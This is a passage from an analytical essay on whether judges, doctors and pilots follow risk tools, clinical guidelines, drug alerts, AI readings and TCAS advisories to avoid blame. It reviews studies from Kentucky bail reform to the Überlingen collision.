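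Both comparisons could overstate the effect, because the law also required that judges be told the risk level, which some may not have heard before. To estimate how often judges were already using it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line changed decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. The remaining 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points.

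She also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could probably see that these defendants were low risk without being told, so a compulsory risk level should have made little difference.

| Cases | Comparison rate of release without money bail | Rise, in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | About 16 | About 50% |
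| Near the moderate–high line | 16% | 6.2 | About 40% |
| Near the line, allowing for newly compulsory risk levels | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66% | About 15 | 22% |

This is strong evidence that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction. Its main weakness is that the period before the law lasts less than three months, because Kentucky had revised the checklist in March. The estimates from that period are therefore noisy, as is the 80% figure that depends on them. But the result for misdemeanours does not use that figure and supports the same conclusion.

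Albright describes two other studies that find large effects of recommendations. Hausman (2024) found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many detainees after it removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the fall could have come from either change. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases where officials had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines, and found that actual sentences followed the errors, whether they were too high or too low. This shows that the recommendations didn't merely reflect how serious the cases were, but judges could have followed them because they trusted the calculation rather than to avoid blame.

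### Whether judges were looking for cover

Albright inferred blame from the judges' decisions and did not measure it. Court records don't show what a judge expected to happen after a bad release, and she describes the results as "consistent with" recommendations reducing liability. At least four other explanations would also account for the rise in lenient bail after June 2011.

Judges may still have learned something from the recommendation. They heard "moderate" rather than a probability, and Albright notes that a risk level shows only how defendants compare with each other. A judge might have inferred from a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants that "moderate" meant safer than it sounded. This could explain part of the rise near the line, but not much of the rise among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors.

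The judges may simply have been obeying the law, since House Bill 463 was a statute and judges are supposed to give weight to statutes whether or not anyone will criticise their decisions. The size of the rise at different scores gives this explanation some support. The rise was 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0 and 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. If judges were seeking cover, one might have expected the smaller rise at a score of 0, where release is least likely to go wrong and cover should be worth least. The comparison isn't decisive, because the size of each rise also depends on how many cases were already close calls, which Albright's model doesn't show.

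Judges might have found it a nuisance to give a reason. It took only a few words on the phone, but the whole decision took only minutes and a judge made many of them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, having to justify only disagreement with an aid was enough to increase agreement. Kentucky introduced the same kind of one-sided rule on the same day as the recommendation, and for the same cases, so neither of Albright's comparisons can separate the effect of the rule from that of the recommendation. A state that required a reason for every bail decision, including lenient ones, would provide a better test.

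The judges may instead have taken the law as a sign of what the legislature wanted and adopted the position it would accept, which is known as the acceptability heuristic. Judges who seek cover are worried that a released defendant might be rearrested, but judges using this heuristic want approval and would follow the recommendation even if every released defendant were certain to behave.

The evidence that recommendations give judges cover is partly anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that New York judges routinely explained releases by saying that "the law forced them to". After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee killed people, critics of the district attorney complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. In these examples, officials and critics use rules and scores to argue about blame, but we can't tell from them how often the prospect of such an argument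 changes a decision. The New York judges were also describing a law that, by their account, left them no choice.

Public opinion supports the cover theory less than the anecdotes do. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, described to Americans a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver kills a pedestrian. In the first of two experiments, about 2,800 respondents each read that an algorithm had recommended probation, that it had recommended prison, or that the judge had decided alone. The judge who followed a recommendation of probation got slightly more blame than the judge who had no advice, by about 9% of the scale, whereas the cover theory predicts less. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Overriding the algorithm also raised blame, by about 6%.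 The differences were small, had no effect on whether people would vote for the judge, and did not appear in the second experiment.

Ozer and colleagues found possible reasons why the averages moved so little. People who trust experts blamed the judge more for overriding the algorithm, while people who distrust them blamed the judge less. Some respondents also thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up the duty to use their own judgment. So the value of cover may depend on who the voters are. Judges may also worry about something a survey doesn't reproduce, such as an opponent running the same story as a television advertisement for a month.

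### Whether the effect lasted

Stevenson evaluated the same Kentucky law in 2018, before Albright isolated the recommendation from the rest of it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports Stevenson's finding that judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then fell just as sharply, as officials' initial support for it waned. Albright's 16-point figure is an average over the two years after the law took effect, so it is compatible with a large early response that later shrank.

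The fading matters for the cover theory because the law stayed in force. A judge in 2013 could point to the legislature's recommendation as easily as a judge in the summer of 2011. If cover were the whole explanation, the effect should have lasted, unless judges discovered that pointing to the law didn't protect them. Instead it weakened along with official enthusiasm, which looks more like judges adjusting to what the people around them seemed to want. But judges could equally have returned to old habits once the training and the memos stopped.

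Even when the recommendation had its largest effect, the share of these cases without money bail rose 16 points from 31%, so judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law advised against it. Albright's model offers a reason for such frequent overrides. The recommendation makes a bad release less damaging to the judge, but hardly anyone can detect a needless detention, with or without a recommendation.

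Judges in Virginia responded similarly to a risk tool for sentencing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes research showing that they changed their sentences when they first received the tool and later relied on it less. They had motives besides self-protection. Following the tool strictly would have meant relatively longer sentences for young defendants, and the judges considered age for reasons other than the risk of reoffending.

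### Judges before an election

Elections change how closely the public watches judges without changing the algorithm they use. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared bail judges who faced re-election in 2017 with colleagues who didn't, in a place where judges run in competitive partisan elections. Just before the election, judges on the ballot became "much more likely" to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

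The sample contains 38,953 cases, but only 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, which limits the election's possible effect on overall bail decisions. If the release rate for these defendants had fallen by ten percentage points, only 2% of all bail decisions would have changed. A change that small could prevent some crimes without noticeably changing the misconduct rate, so the flat misconduct rate is fairly weak evidence that the extra detentions achieved nothing.

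The pattern looks like defensive deference, but judges who ignored the algorithm completely might produce it too. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain gives an opponent a damaging story, especially in the weeks before a vote. Voters may also prefer detention, and a judge who wants to please them will detain the defendants who look most dangerous first, even without consulting the algorithm. Those are also the defendants the algorithm recommends detaining.

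Judges seem to become harsher at election time for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Facing South's *How judicial elections contribute to mass incarceration* (2019) describes Kyung Park's dissertation on racial bias in sentencing in Kansas, which found that incarceration rose by 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points in election years. This increase can't be subtracted from the bail result, because sentencing and bail are different decisions and the finding comes from research on racial disparities. But it makes it hard to assume that the algorithm caused the change.

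Looking at how judges respond to recommendations to release would help to separate the explanations. Before an election, a judge who defers to the tool should follow these recommendations more often, and one who defers to voters should follow them less often. A judge who wants cover should become stricter mainly where the file contains a recommendation to detain. It would also help to compare defendants just above and just below the algorithm's cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. These defendants pose almost the same risk, so if the gap in how judges treat them widened before an election, the recommendation would be the likely cause.

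### Frequent overrides

Outside election season, the judges in this study often released defendants the algorithm recommended detaining. Angelova and colleagues report in their appendix that 67% of defendants with a detention recommendation got out at some point before their case ended. Judges detained only 12% of those with a release recommendation. They overrode the algorithm in 23% of all cases, and more than half of those overrides were releases. These figures are hard to reconcile with a simple story in which a warning on file frightens judges into agreeing. Most of the time, apparently, either the warning didn't frighten them much or other considerations, such as a crowded jail or the law's preference for release, mattered more.

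Most overrides made the decisions worse. To judge them, researchers have to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) did this with new quasi-experimental methods in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that weaker judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address predicted little. The 2025 study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people, too few to say with confidence what sets them apart.

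For nine judges out of ten, more deference would have improved decisions, whether it came from trust or from fear. Scrutiny could achieve this only if it made judges follow the algorithm more often, whether it recommended release or detention. But scrutiny can also lead judges to depart from the algorithm. Albright notes a finding by the same team that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime, and Esthappan describes these harsher decisions as departures from the risk scores. Judges followed the tool's detention recommendations more before an election, and departed from the tool to detain more people after a frightening crime. Both shifts were towards detention, which suggests that judges were responding more to the public's fears than to the recommendation.

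### Judges who ignore the tool

Some judges pay little attention to risk tools, and a recommendation can't provide much cover in a courthouse where nobody expects a judge to follow it. Albright cites Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), on judges' resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending, among the work showing how far use can depart from what designers expect. Esthappan describes research in a southern county where judges saw risk scores as a way to supervise them and take the skill out of their work, and in effect ignored the scores. *Judging Risk* found that judges in Virginia varied widely in how they used risk assessment at sentencing and were divided over its value.

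Elsewhere judges follow the tools quite often. In one trial covered by *Man and machine*, judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, 70% of the time. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tools' recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges reported often deciding in line with the tools but did not report often agreeing with the scores. Defensive deference would produce such a gap, but so would coincidence, since a judge can think a score is poorly constructed and still reach the same decision for other reasons.

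Esthappan's interviews suggest that judges sometimes use risk scores for cover without deferring to them. Between July 2022 and July 2023, he interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, as well as prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers. The judges, who were under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny, cited scores selectively, mostly to justify punitive decisions. A judge who already intends to detain someone can cite a high score and not mention a low one. Court data would record the high-score case as agreement with the tool, even though the judge would have made the same decision without it.

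## Clinical guidelines and alerts as the defensible choice

A doctor who sends the wrong patient home may have to defend the decision in court. Lawyers on both sides of such cases use clinical guidelines, which are written recommendations from medical societies or government panels on how to treat a particular kind of patient. A guideline is a simple decision aid because it gives the same advice for every patient who fits its description. Hospitals also use software that warns doctors about risks as they prescribe. Doctors who follow a guideline or warning can cite it later to defend their decision, but how much this protects them depends on how courts and colleagues view it.

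### The standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. American courts traditionally measured the standard by custom, so doctors who did what most of their colleagues did were protected from liability even if the practice was outdated. Many states have since dropped that test, and others ignore it in practice, according to Peters (2024).

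In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law influence many courts, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. The restatement defines reasonable care as what similar medical providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* explains that this sometimes allows juries to reject a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards.

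Both versions of the standard compare a doctor with other doctors, so a doctor who wants to be safe has to predict what colleagues will tell a jury, which may differ from what the research supports.

### Guidelines for and against doctors

A doctor can cite a guideline to show that competent colleagues would have done the same, and a patient can cite one that the doctor ignored. The restatement gives more weight to the doctor's use. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel created by the federal government, advises that women at ordinary risk don't need a mammogram more than once every two years. Suppose a doctor tells such a patient that she can skip her annual scan, and she is diagnosed with stage 3 cancer 20 months after her last one.

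If the patient sues and her expert testifies that annual scans are better, the doctor can answer with the task force's guideline alone, and a jury may find that enough. But if the patient has no expert and relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice to scan every year, her claim fails. According to Hall, this is because doctors can often reasonably treat the same condition in more than one way, and because guidelines often describe ideal care rather than the acceptable minimum.

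In the blame model, this rule lowers *F*, the blame for wrongly following the guideline, and leaves *O*, the blame for wrongly departing from it, roughly unchanged. Suppose each mistake used to bring blame of 2.5 and the rule cuts *F* to 1. With *L* and *a* both at 1, the deference threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.36. So a court can encourage defensive deference without punishing overrides more harshly.

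In *A Bridge Too Far*, Stewart and Peck (2025) urge courts to reject the rule. Both are leading patients' lawyers who helped draft the restatement, and they object that the rule lets doctors use guidelines in their defense without giving patients an equivalent way to use guidelines against them. Hall replies that the rule protects doctors less than they suggest, because a patient's experts can still challenge the guideline and the jury can still side with those experts.

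Stewart and Peck also point out that many guidelines contradict each other. In their notes, they cite a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 organisations. With so many to choose from, a doctor may be able to decide first and then find a guideline that supports the decision, much as some judges cite a risk score only when it supports what they already intended to do.

### Maine's safe harbour

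Maine went further and created a safe harbour, a rule that protects doctors who follow an approved guideline. Its legislature wanted to reduce defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Under a 1990 law, committees of specialists chose 19 guidelines in anaesthesia, emergency medicine, radiology, and obstetrics and gynaecology, and the state licensing board turned them into regulations. From January 1992, the 400 or more doctors who had signed up could defend against a malpractice claim by showing that they had followed a guideline. Patients could not use a guideline against a doctor who had not followed it unless the doctor brought it up first.

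One of the guidelines covered people who arrive at an emergency department strapped to a board after a car crash. Doctors usually X-rayed their necks whatever the examination showed, because they feared a lawsuit over a missed fracture. The guideline advised that a conscious patient with no neck pain and no signs of nerve damage didn't need the X-ray. Doctors could therefore use it to defend skipping the X-ray, even though fear of blame usually pushes them to do more.

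In eight years, no doctor used the defence in court. The 19 guidelines probably covered no more than 1 or 2% of malpractice cases, so there were few chances to use it. Defence lawyers also disliked it. They preferred to present a caring doctor who had thought hard about the patient, and they worried that jurors would have less sympathy for one who seemed to work from a checklist.

Nobody knows whether the law reduced needless X-rays. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995), a review by the US Congress's auditing agency, found too little usable data to tell, partly because the state's main malpractice insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems. A defence can reassure doctors even if nobody uses it, so the lack of court cases doesn't prove that the law had no effect. But the lawyer and the insurer choose the defence, and if they won't cite the guideline, following it gives a doctor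 little protection. Florida and Minnesota created similar defences, which Trail and Allen's *Government Created Medical Practice Guidelines* discusses alongside Maine's.

### A lawsuit over following the guidelines

In *Winners and Losers*, Merenstein (2004) describes being sued after he followed national guidelines that many other doctors ignored. In July 1999, as a trainee family doctor, he examined a 53-year-old man and, according to his notes, explained the risks and benefits of screening for prostate cancer. The screening test, which measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, can detect cancer early, but it also raises false alarms and finds tumours that would never have caused harm. Nearly all the national guidelines therefore recommended that doctors discuss the test with the patient and decide together. The man was not tested. His next doctor ordered the test without discussing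 it, and the man turned out to have incurable cancer.

At the trial in June 2003, the patient's lawyer argued that Merenstein should simply have ordered the test. Four doctors testified that they tested men over 50 without discussing it, and Merenstein concedes that more than half of all doctors probably did the same. The lawyer also attacked evidence-based medicine, calling it a way to save money. The jury cleared Merenstein but found his training programme liable for $1 million.

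The programme had the research, the guidelines and several national experts on its side, but the jury sided with four doctors who described what they usually did. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so this reading of the verdict is partly Merenstein's. He had expected the patient to deny that they ever discussed screening, and some jurors may have doubted his notes, though it would then be odd for them to clear him and blame the programme. The guidelines had also changed. Major medical organisations were still recommending the test in the early 1990s (Woolf and Krist, 2005, *The Liability of Giving Patients a Choice*), and the four doctors may have formed their habits then. The restatement's rule would have strengthened the programme's case, but a jury could still have preferred the four doctors.

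The safest course for a Virginia doctor who wanted to avoid blame was apparently to order the test for every man over 50. Merenstein himself began to practice more defensively in the year before the trial. He stopped discussing the risks and benefits of screening, ordered more tests of other kinds and referred more patients to specialists.

His former colleagues changed much less. The practice happened to be taking part in a study of prostate screening that gave doctors and patients questionnaires after each check-up. Krist, Woolf and Johnson (2007), in *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer Screening Before and After Losing a Lawsuit*, compared 180 patients from before the whole practice knew about the case with 165 from after Merenstein published his account. PSA testing rose from 84% to 90%. Doctors said they had made the decision alone in 11.1% of visits, up from 3.3%, but patients'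 answers showed no clear change in who decided, how long the discussion lasted or how many topics it covered.

National testing rates stayed roughly flat over the same period, so the rise at the practice may well have been a reaction to the lawsuit. But the study was not designed to test this, and 84% of patients were already having the test, which left little room for an increase. The result suggests that a verdict against their employer can make doctors somewhat more defensive without changing most of what they do.

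### Antibiotics and a written justification

Where the accepted standard is sound, pressure to follow it can help patients. Antibiotics do nothing for colds and other viral infections, and guidelines advise against them, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce such prescribing. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three for 18 months. They assigned whole practices (cluster randomisation) so that clinicians working side by side would get the same treatment.

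"Suggested alternatives" was a prompt that listed other treatments. "Accountable justification" was a prompt for clinicians who ordered an antibiotic to type a reason, which would appear in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record would read "no justification given", but they could avoid the note by cancelling the order. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were among the top performers, those who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

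The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for infections that didn't warrant them.

| Group | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (could be due to chance) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 |

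This is strong evidence that people can be more likely to follow a known standard when they have to justify departing from it. The control group's large improvement suggests that other things helped too. All the clinicians had been trained on the guidelines and knew researchers were studying their prescriptions. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a smaller pilot of the same three methods, in which the rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% over a year, but none of the methods made a significant difference for these infections. The rate fell so far among everyone that any one method could add little.

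Some clinicians may have complied just to avoid typing a sentence, as with Jones and colleagues' rule about justifying disagreement with an aid. But the emails reduced prescribing by nearly as much without adding any work to an order. They didn't expose anyone to blame for a particular prescription either, so clinicians evidently cared for its own sake about how they compared with their colleagues.

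The clinicians who complied may not have been deferring against their own judgment. Many probably knew that the antibiotic was useless and had been prescribing it to satisfy patients who expected one. The note in the record would have given them a second audience with opposing expectations, and perhaps made it easier to say no to patients.

The effect of the justifications didn't last after the prompts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that a year after the trial ended, unnecessary prescribing had risen again in all three groups, and only the peer comparison group was still doing better than the control group. One would expect this if the clinicians had been responding to the prospect of a note in the record rather than changing their minds about antibiotics.

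### Why doctors override most drug alerts

Drug-safety alerts are the main problem for the idea that doctors defer to protect themselves. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software displays a warning and logs the response. A lawyer could use that log after an accident, yet doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Across 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in one year, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. Recent papers, including *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), still report rates above 90% for some systems.

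The usual reply is that most alerts aren't worth obeying. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The blame model predicts overrides there even if wrong overrides bring much more blame than wrong acceptances, because an alert that is right 8% of the time is far below a threshold of 0.29, or even 0.20. To make a doctor who cared only about blame obey every alert, a wrong override would have to bring more than 11 times as much blame as a wrong acceptance. High override rates are therefore compatible with fear of blame, but they suggest that defensive deference requires an aid that is right fairly often.

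Another reply is that when doctors override alerts often, overriding becomes normal and therefore legally safe. If nine colleagues in ten would have dismissed the same warning, an expert witness can tell the jury so. If this is right, doctors will override less when alerts are rarer and more important, because each override will look more unusual.

Some of the evidence fits. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission cut its alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new system more readily. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that at one hospital, low-level "reminders" stopped only 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, while "warnings" stopped 54.2% and "mandatory" alerts stopped 96.9%. But the mandatory alerts may have left doctors little choice, in which case complying with them wasn't deference.

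Other results fit less well. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that doctors in primary care practices at two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 60% of alerts, even after staff had screened out unimportant ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study in which doctors overrode 87.3% of the most severe interaction alerts. Over half of the alerts in that study concerned a common anti-nausea drug taken with others that can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a "severe" label doesn't guarantee that a doctor will find the warning useful.

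Doctors may override an alert because they know something about the patient that the software doesn't take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but works out to about 4% for those who had not. Doctors who overrode out of habit, or because everyone else did, would have had no reason to treat the two groups so differently.

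Many overrides are also only partial rejections of an alert's advice. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons logged were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). These doctors kept the prescription but said they would follow part of the advice. Some presumably did, and others may have picked the answer that would look best in the record. Either way, one click on the menu gave them a recorded justification for the override.

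Doctors may override an alert even after discussing it with a colleague. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors who wanted to prescribe a drug pair that the manufacturers warned against had to phone a pharmacist for a password and hear the reasons against it. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. Perhaps the call didn't discourage more of them because they could later defend an override by saying they had consulted a pharmacist.

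None of these override studies measured how much blame doctors expected, so they can't show that common overrides feel safer. They also offer little evidence that overrides are nearly always sound. In the 23-study review, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In the Harvard practices it was 68.2%, although that sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often.

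### Doctors' fears and jurors' judgments

Alerts are usually brief and often trivial, whereas an AI reading of a scan bears directly on the diagnosis. Mock jurors seem to blame doctors more for overriding a correct reading, and slightly less for agreeing with a mistaken one, than when no AI was used. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

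The radiologist's workflow can matter as much. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State, 2026) reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors in which the AI again found the bleed and the radiologist again missed it. About 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, but 53% did when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A hospital could therefore reduce the legal risk of overriding the AI by requiring a first reading without it. Neither experiment included a radiologist who wrongly agreed with a false alarm, an error that could have denied a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug. It is therefore still unknown whether jurors would blame a radiologist less for wrongly accepting an "abnormal" result than for wrongly rejecting one.

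Jurors also care whether the treatment an AI recommends is standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, accepting the advice protected the doctor. If it had recommended something unusual, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave no similar protection. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found much the same among 1,202 Americans and 248 German doctors, who were included because German courts rely on doctors as experts. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, the Americans gave 5.45 to a doctor who accepted standard advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The German doctors gave 6.03 and 5.31. All four scores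 are on the favourable side of the scale, so respondents rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable, but not as unreasonable.

Doctors' own fears also give them reason to defer, but those fears vary a good deal. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) worried about legal trouble if their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from an AI's recommendation. Of the 20 clinicians in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), three had similar worries about not following an AI, while two thought AI could help them document and defend their decisions. Doctors may overestimate the legal risk. Most malpractice claims settle, and in official figures that Stewart and Peck cite from trials in 1996 and 2001, patients won only about a quarter of the cases that reached a verdict.

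There is little evidence that these fears change how doctors use AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), a large review of research on doctors' attitudes, found only three studies that dealt with malpractice and four that dealt with liability. It also reports that most doctors say they would rely on their own judgment or a colleague's if an AI disagreed with them. That is the opposite of defensive deference, though people may not predict their own behaviour well. The closest to a behavioural test is still the small experiment in which radiologists followed wrong advice slightly more often when the AI's results would stay on file.

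Uncertainty about the law could also keep some doctors from using AI at all, since an unused program leaves no warning in the record. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (2026), an international survey, found that only 41.6% of respondents felt that responsibilities and liabilities were clear. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke advises that the safest course for now is to use AI to confirm a judgment rather than replace it. A doctor who takes this advice still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees, and the disagreement may already be in the record.

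## Aviation procedures that require crews to follow the system

Aviation rules require airline pilots to follow a climb or descent command from their collision-avoidance system, even if an air traffic controller has just ordered the opposite. This leaves them much less choice than doctors, who can often defend either following a guideline or departing from it.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that report altitude. If one comes too close, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", and a green band on the vertical speed indicator shows how fast to climb. The pilots usually have to fly the manoeuvre themselves and should begin within five seconds.

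When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. According to an estimate in Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed*, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second desk, with a faulty phone line and without the screen display that normally warned of conflicts. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes what followed.

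| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | – |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the captain complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | – |
| 22 | – | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | – | Crew reports its descent to the controller |
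| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | – |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain said the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had turned back to the Airbus, did not hear the Boeing crew report their descent. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

BFU suggests that the captain may have made his decision because he had great confidence in controllers, had doubts about TCAS, or did not know that it normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advisory. It does not list fear of blame as a possible reason. The investigators could not tell which reason applied, but they thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

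The written rules could have supported following either the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions but prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. International procedures gave captains "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but instructed pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

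The guide warned that "fear of later scrutiny by authorities" could make crews slow to follow TCAS. This was the manufacturer's opinion about pilots, and no one had measured it, but the fear is very similar to the one behind defensive deference. Here it would make pilots less likely to follow the aid, because they would protect themselves by obeying the controller.

### Why compliance is compulsory

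Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller had told them. The rules now require this. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of a European rule, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

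A rule this strict makes sense partly because crews have so little time. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 700 knots, and the first advisories came 36 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night and at that height nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's altitude or path by eye. The other aircraft appears small until the last few seconds, then grows very quickly. The BFU concluded that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS.

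The other reason is that the two crews must manoeuvre in opposite directions. If each crew tossed a coin to decide whether to climb or descend, they would choose the same direction half the time. According to training guidance in the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, a crew that ignores its advisory also makes the other aircraft's system less effective than if the crew's own aircraft had carried no system.

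TCAS can reverse its advisories when one crew goes the wrong way, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen, the two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

A crew that understands all this should judge an advisory very likely to be right, with a probability well above any deference threshold that fear of blame might produce. Whether the crew then complies out of trust in TCAS or fear of the investigators makes little difference to safety. The rule also gives each crew a reason to expect the other to comply.

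### How often pilots comply

Pilots still depart from the rule fairly often. *TCAS RA Survey* reports on 3,800 voluntary responses from pilots in 90 countries. About 36% had received an advisory in the previous five years, and about 15% of those had been involved in at least one case where the crew did not follow an advisory properly. The paper estimates that crews fail to follow about 11% of advisories.

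Radar data suggest a much worse record. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories issued over 12 months in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's summary of the work, classifies only 38% as followed. In 58% of cases the crew either did not respond or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

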